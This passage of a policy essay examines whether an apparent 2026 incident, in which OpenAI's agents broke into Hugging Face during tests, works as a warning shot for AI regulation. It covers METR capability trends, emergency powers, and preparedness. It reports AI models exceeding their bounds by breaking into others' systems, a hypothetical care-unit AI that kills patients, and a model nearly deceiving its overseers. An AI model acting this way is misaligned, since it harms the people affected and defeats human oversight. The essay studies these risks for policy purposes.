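| Unexpected | Partly | Researchers had long warned of such an event, but few other people expected it |
| Attributed | Yes | OpenAI itself said that its models were responsible |
| Backlash | Partly | Some politicians and company heads wanted restraint, while others resisted it |
| Policy ready | Partly | A bill appeared in two days, but might not cover such a breach |

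The breach could be clearly traced to AI, which would probably not be true of a pandemic. Its main weakness as a warning was that few people could feel its effects. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* quoted the chief executive, Clément Delangue, calling it "very weird and unprecedented", which suggests bafflement more than fear. In the same month, a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. That could affect people's homes, but investigators had not confirmed that AI played any part.

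Whether the breach came early enough for societies to act depends on whose forecast is right. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei warned on 12 September that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. If he is right, the danger could arrive by mid-March 2027, about ten weeks after the new Congress meets. If his forecast is too pessimistic by several years, the breach came early enough.

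The backlash was also less hostile to AI than it may appear. Because of the breach, OpenAI slowed the release of its own model, but it also rallied the industry against AI-powered cyberattacks, and that campaign may help sell AI for defence.

The eight criteria leave out some of what blocked a law. They describe an event and the state of the policies that might respond to it, but not who holds power or how many of those people can block a law. An incident that met all eight criteria in September 2026 would still have come when the president opposed regulation and Congress was about to leave for an election.

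### Whether attention lasted

Hobbhahn imagined a public that forgets a deadly AI disaster within a week. The breach of Hugging Face killed nobody, yet senators were opening inquiries into it seven weeks later. It was still part of the debate over legislation at the end of November, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed it. Over the autumn, AI also rose among the issues Americans wanted Washington to deal with.

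The breach returned to the news when OpenAI and the auditors published their reports in late August, again when Coxon resigned, and again when the company heads called for a slowdown. Without these events, attention might have faded by mid-August. A forecaster who looks only at how quickly interest in a single story falls will underestimate how long new stories can keep a subject in the news.

Later break-ins seem to have drawn less political attention. None of the responses in the table began with the incidents at Anthropic, Meta or Google, and Hawley and Van Hollen addressed their letters to OpenAI. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary news judgement, because the first event of its kind is more surprising. Differences in scale would too, since the breach of Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents.

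Hawley also used the later cases to strengthen his argument, asking about "other incidents of AI models going rogue". He treated the series as a reason to investigate, whereas people who had become used to break-ins would treat the fifth as routine. Researchers could check which reaction was more common by counting stories in the same newspapers for four weeks after each disclosure and comparing incidents of similar severity. Much less coverage of a later break-in would be stronger evidence of habituation if that break-in was as large as the first.

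### What optimists and pessimists can fairly claim

Optimists can say that a harmless incident was enough to alarm people. Republicans and Democrats proposed a power to shut down AI systems within two days, more than a thousand insiders asked for a way to slow the technology, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that it was moving too fast. A forecast that politicians would ignore such an incident until people died would have been badly wrong. An incident that killed a thousand people would very probably prompt a stronger response.

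Pessimists can reply that none of this yet limits what a developer may build. The one bill prompted directly by the breach might not have applied to it, nobody can check whether the companies are slowing down as they promised, and the two most important governments did not join the Paris Call. They can add that Hobbhahn also predicted no government would pass a major law, and that this part of his forecast has held so far.

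It is too early to count the lack of a law against the optimists, though. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and created an aviation agency about two years after the collision over the Grand Canyon. On the same timetable, a law prompted by the breach of Hugging Face would arrive between December 2027 and the summer of 2028. Even that may be too optimistic, because both disasters are well known partly for leading to laws, and many others led to none.

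## Whether a strong reaction would be early enough and well aimed

Governments could react forcefully to AI and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. They might act after the most dangerous systems exist, or restrict the wrong thing. The problem might also be too hard for any policy they would seriously consider.

### How far AI moves while a law is made

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for the evaluation group METR in November that the length of task AI can do was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. If a law takes *t* months and the doubling time is *d* months, then by the time the law takes effect the length of task has grown by a factor of

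2^(*t*/*d*)

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, a law that takes 24 months arrives after 6.7 doublings, when AI can do tasks roughly a hundred times as long. A law that takes 36 months arrives after ten doublings, when the tasks are roughly a thousand times as long. The last column of the table uses the slower doubling time of about seven months that METR (2026) had found for 2019 to 2025.

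| Time until the rule takes effect | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 1,024 times | 35 times |

Twenty-four months is a fair guess for how long a law takes to come into effect after it is proposed. In California, about 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and its milder successor, SB 53, taking effect. The European Union took 52 months from proposing its AI Act to applying the rules for general-purpose models.

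The growth figures are less certain than the doubling time, because a small error in the doubling time compounds. LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for doubts about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but even a 10% error would put the growth over 24 months anywhere between 67-fold and 170-fold.

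Forecasts of particular milestones give a second way to judge the delay. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. A law that took effect 24 months after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face would arrive in July 2028, which by this forecast would be after the milestone. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They also assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so quoting the forecast without that assumption misrepresents it as an unconditional prediction.

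### Why task length is not a measure of danger

A hundredfold rise in the length of tasks an AI system can complete does not mean a hundredfold rise in danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this length as the one at which a system should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with answers that a computer can check. How dangerous a system is also depends on what it tends to do, what it can access, and how well people have defended its possible targets.

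AI's abilities are also very uneven. In a January note on the limits of the measure, a METR researcher (2026) wrote that AI could handle tasks of similar length in mathematics, but that the tasks it could do by looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. One leading model managed only about two minutes' worth of work at making coffee in a real kitchen.

Work inside companies is messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the task lengths AI can handle, based on METR's figures, with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted. If it keeps growing that slowly, the hundredfold growth in the table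 will greatly overstate how much more AI can do in practice.

Equal multiples of task length also aren't equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

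A 50% success rate has no special connection with danger either, so AI systems can become dangerous earlier or later than task length suggests. An attacker who can try 60 times, with a 5% chance each time, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent, and could therefore do harm with a system well below METR's threshold. But an AI system that had to get through ten stages undetected, with a 50% chance at each, would succeed in only about one in a thousand attempts.

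Very long tasks are also hard to interpret. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundred times that is about 16 months of full-time work. METR's researcher thinks speculating about such figures is risky, because people usually do months-long jobs together and none of the test tasks involves talking to a person.

The calculation does show that a law drafted now will be based on systems that are several generations out of date when it takes effect. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring developers to test for broad kinds of danger before each release, rather than listing in the law the abilities that worry people today.

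### How quickly emergency powers work

Emergency powers are much faster. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, American aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft in the country to land, and the airspace was clear soon after noon. In March 2020 President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Two weeks later he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry, to order General Motors to make ventilators. In Britain ministers put lockdown rules into force that month before Parliament had voted on them. If officials restricted AI within three weeks of an incident, the length of task AI could do would have grown by only about 14% in that time.

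A government can issue an order faster than it can pass a law, so a late strong reaction is more promising than the timetable for laws suggests, though a quick order may not be effective. The government could probably switch off a few large data centres in a day if it knew where they were, but it could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded, or shut down a laboratory in another country.

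Emergency orders are also easy to undo. Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which is partly why the next president could revoke it on his first day. Courts can cancel orders too. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure within two months because no law had authorised it. A halt to AI development might have to last for years, and if a court or a new president could cancel it, companies would have a reason to keep their teams together and wait.

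### Clumsy rules

Matthew Barnett expected strong regulation of AI, but he worried that legislators would write it badly. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with support from both parties to stop people copying films and music illegally. The act made it an offence to break the digital locks on them, often even when the copying itself would have been lawful. Some critics argue that it discouraged research on cryptography and so made computers less secure.

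There is good evidence that researchers felt threatened. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music protection after the recording industry warned them of possible legal action under the act. They presented it a few months later, after going to court. American officials did not grant a broad exemption for good-faith security research until 2015.

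Legislators could easily repeat this mistake with AI. After a frightening incident, they might, with good intentions, make it a crime to bypass a model's safeguards. Criminals would do it anyway, while independent researchers who bypass safeguards to find weaknesses would need legal advice before they could start. The public could then end up knowing less about the danger.

Rules can also miss their target because the technology changes. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, by one estimate, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs fell as fast while Congress debated the bill for two years, a system that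 cost just over $100 million to train at the start would cost about $10 million by the end, and the law would not cover it.

Legislators could let a regulator change the threshold. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the department that reviews the law's definitions can only recommend changes to the legislature. But a regulator with wide discretion may also make mistakes, and companies will pressure it long after the public has stopped watching. Experts who follow Barnett's advice to focus on the quality of rules could miss the policy window while they wait for a perfect draft.

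### Money for defence instead of limits

Governments may also respond to an AI disaster by paying for protection against AI without restricting its development. For many dangers this would be a good use of money. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to a disaster into five steps: someone develops the system, other people get access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the harm spreads. Most proposals for controlling advanced AI act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues argue for more work on the last three, which they call adaptation.

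A criminal might use AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company could keep the staff's names and addresses off the internet, so that the criminal doesn't know whom to email (avoidance). It could train its staff and limit how many of them can open secret files (defence). It could plant misleading documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are worth less to a foreign buyer (remedy).

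Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation becomes more important as training gets cheaper. A government can watch a handful of companies that are able to build a dangerous system, but once thousands of people can build one, it would have to supervise small firms and perhaps private citizens, which would be impractical and unpleasant. Limits also stop useful work. Refusing to discuss viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders medical students.

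However, they present adaptation as a complement to limits, and a government under pressure might treat it as a substitute. Defence is easier to agree on than limits, because companies profit from selling it and nobody has to give up a product. But defence can fail to keep up with attacks. Suppose criminals attack a country's hospitals 100 times a year and succeed 10% of the time, causing ten serious breaches. New defences halve the success rate, but cheaper AI raises the number of attacks to 400. The hospitals then suffer 20 breaches a year, even though the new defences work.

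Relying on defence is hardest to justify for loss of control. Better security would make it harder for a rogue system to break into other computers, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest that this would help considerably. But if developers build systems that outthink the people defending against them, those people may have to rely on other AI systems that they do not fully understand or control.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

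The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan fear that governments will overreach. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is so unlike earlier technologies that it justifies extraordinary government action.

They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. They accept that such measures can be justified, but want stronger reasons for measures with more of these features. The table applies their criteria to three possible responses to AI. The entries are judgements made for this comparison and do not come from the essay.

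| Response | Acts before harm? | Burdens people not responsible for the harm? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA | Yes | Slightly | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Sometimes | Depends on the incident | No, though officials could then order shutdowns themselves |
| A presidential order halting the training of new models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

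Their main practical objection is to what they call nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict downloadable models, then access to models over the internet, and perhaps the publication of research. They ask people who favour extraordinary measures where they would stop.

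They also give examples of governments that went too far with earlier technologies. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any description of bomb-making on the internet. Congress later passed a much narrower version. In the same decade, the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Officials and courts eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

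As an alternative, they propose resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments would pay experts to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools, power grids and small public agencies, and reward people who report software flaws. To guard against biological attacks, governments would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and they do not rely on any single safeguard working.

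The essay makes a good case about misuse. A company that sells a general-purpose tool is only indirectly responsible for what a criminal does with it, much as a shop that sells knives is. But in the summer of 2026, the companies' own models broke into other people's systems during the companies' tests. A rule about such tests would not be very extraordinary by the essay's criteria, because it would burden the people directly responsible and respond to something that had already happened.

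Resilience, the alternative Kapoor and Narayanan propose, also has a timing problem. They write that it needs many agencies and businesses to cooperate, that the American government is bad at this, and that its record on resilience so far is disappointing. They want it to improve, but thousands of hospitals and power companies may take longer to strengthen their defences than Congress takes to pass a law. They accept that delaying access to a new model can give defenders time, and they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long a delay governments should impose.

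Their worry about permanent powers is reasonable. The national emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025, because every later president had renewed it. The essay also cites the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Their dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government used a security power against a developer that wanted limits on AI, which is a reason to doubt that such powers would serve only safety.

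### How much depends on the difficulty of the problem

A prompt and well-designed response might still fail if AI is very hard to make safe. In 2023 Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that the case for expecting AI to destroy humanity rests mainly on claims about alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) and deployment, and only slightly on claims about society. Deployment here means using the first safe and powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

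He was answering critics who thought pessimists had neglected or misjudged how society would respond. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, suspected that MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, because it assumed that people would react too late and fail to cooperate. Schubert had made a related complaint that, of the ten reasons for pessimism in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, written by Bensinger, nine were about AI systems and only one was about society's response.

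Bensinger replied by distinguishing strong claims, which go well beyond what most people would assume, from weak ones, which most people could accept. The first of his ten reasons is a strong claim that AI able to do science as people do will probably far surpass them immediately or very soon afterwards. An example of a weak claim is that governments will handle AI about as well as they handle other hard problems. He thought that weak claims about society were enough, given strong claims about AI. Someone can predict that a town will not build a sound dam in a week without having a low opinion of the town.

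People who agree about how society will respond can therefore disagree greatly about the risk. Suppose Asha and Ben both put the chance of a strong response at 70%, but Asha thinks safety is an ordinary engineering problem and Ben agrees with Bensinger.

| | Risk with a strong response | Risk without one | Overall risk if a strong response is 70% likely | Overall risk if it is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
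| Asha | 5% | 50% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| Ben | 70% | 90% | 76% | 72% |

If better evidence convinced both Asha and Ben that a strong response was 90% likely, Asha's estimate would nearly halve, while Ben's would fall by only four points. Ben would need reasons to believe that alignment is easier than he thinks to be reassured.

Moskovitz objected that deployment is partly a social matter, because it depends on whether companies race, governments regulate them and developers publish their models. Bensinger agreed that the categories overlap. He said the deployment problem followed from a mixture of claims, including the technical claim that powerful AI would not need an enormous computer and the social claim that, among many people able to run a dangerous system, at least one would do so. The social claim assumes little, since one reckless person is enough to make it true, however responsible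 everybody else is.

But Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) hold in *The Problem* that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert the catastrophe. If so, Ben's table needs a third possibility, an extreme response that brings the risk down to, say, 10%. His estimate then depends on how likely he thinks that response is, and sleepwalk bias could affect that judgement like any other forecast of what people will do.

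The historical evidence is mixed on how likely an extreme response would be. In 2020 governments closed much of their economies within weeks, which few people had expected, but they kept the strictest rules for only months at a time. A halt to AI might have to last for decades and bind rival powers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspectors might do better with AI as long as training a frontier model still requires large data centres, which are easier to find than biological laboratories.

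### Why a warning shot may not come to the rescue

Some people who worry about AI hope that a limited disaster will convince others that they are right. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this hope is callous and mistaken. In her view, a disaster becomes a warning shot only if people already know what it would mean. Otherwise, she expects them to be confused, blame something else, or accept the disaster as normal.

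She imagines that an AI system running the machines in intensive care units decides that its patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or does not believe them. When something similar happens, people worry less because they have heard such news before.

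According to Elmore, a warning shot is effective when people already know what would confirm the danger, quickly recognise that it has happened, and see something they can do next. ChatGPT had this effect on her. She knew enough about language and computing to have firm expectations about what machines could not do, and when one held a conversation, she left her job and started campaigning. In the Turing test, a machine tries to seem human in conversation. When there was evidence that AI could pass versions of it, she thinks experts wasted that evidence by arguing about whether the tests were the right ones.

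But her own reaction is weak evidence of how other people will react. Concern about AI rose sharply among Americans after ChatGPT appeared, and most of them had presumably never studied linguistics. OpenAI also said at once that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, whereas people in her hospital story spent weeks blaming a power cut. Her argument about what follows the shock is stronger, since observers disagreed about what the breach meant, and the first bill came from politicians who had probably prepared much of it beforehand.

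One reader of Elmore's essay thought she had attacked a weak version of the idea, since people can prepare for warning shots without relying on them alone. Another suggested that a shock could be too great, because people may refuse to believe something very frightening. Elmore agreed that campaigners should prepare for moments when politicians are unusually attentive, but insisted that somebody has to do the slow work of persuasion first.

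### What preparation would consist of

Campaigners can prepare by explaining the danger in advance, keeping draft laws ready and getting to know the officials who might use them. They also have to protect their credibility. If they present every software fault as proof that AI is out of control, people may ignore them when a serious incident comes.

Governments need more practical preparation. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which AI first speeds up a company's research two- or threefold. The next model speeds it up tenfold, and tests suggest that the model can nearly deceive its overseers. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Under competitive pressure, the company keeps using the model until nobody can control it.

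The start of this scenario no longer looks remote. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The scenario's figure is for the pace of research rather than progress, so the two may not be directly comparable.

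Wasil and colleagues recommend ten steps for the American government. The table matches most of them with the problems they would solve in an emergency.

| Problem in an emergency | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Officials hear of the danger too late | Regular interviews with developers' staff, and inspectors based inside the companies |
| Worried employees do not know whom to tell | A hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency |
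| Agencies argue about who is in charge | A clear division of duties, and a permanent emergency unit |
| Leaders argue about whether the danger is serious enough | Written response plans, with triggers that activate them |
| The plan does not work in practice | Regular drills |
| Thieves steal a model that nobody can recall | Strong security before developers build such a model |
| Other governments misread what is happening | Agreed limits and a fast way to communicate |

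Preparation could save much of the time a law usually takes. If officials did 18 months of a 24-month process beforehand, a rule could take effect six months after a warning shot. At the latest pace METR has reported, the length of tasks AI can do would grow about threefold in those six months, instead of a hundredfold over the full 24.

Writing emergency powers into law in advance could also answer part of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to them. A legislature that is not in a panic can define when officials may order a system shut down, let courts review the order, and make it expire unless legislators renew it. Officials could then act within days under a law that elected representatives had debated.

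Triggers are the hardest part to get right. Companies and the public will learn to ignore a trigger that is set too low and causes false alarms, while one set too high may go off only after a system has escaped. A trigger based on METR's measure would have both faults, since it might halt a harmless coding assistant but miss a less capable system that criminals could use thousands of times. Drills can reveal some of these mistakes, and a government can hold them without new legislation. It would probably need a law to put inspectors inside unwilling companies, so slow lawmaking would delay part of the preparation too.
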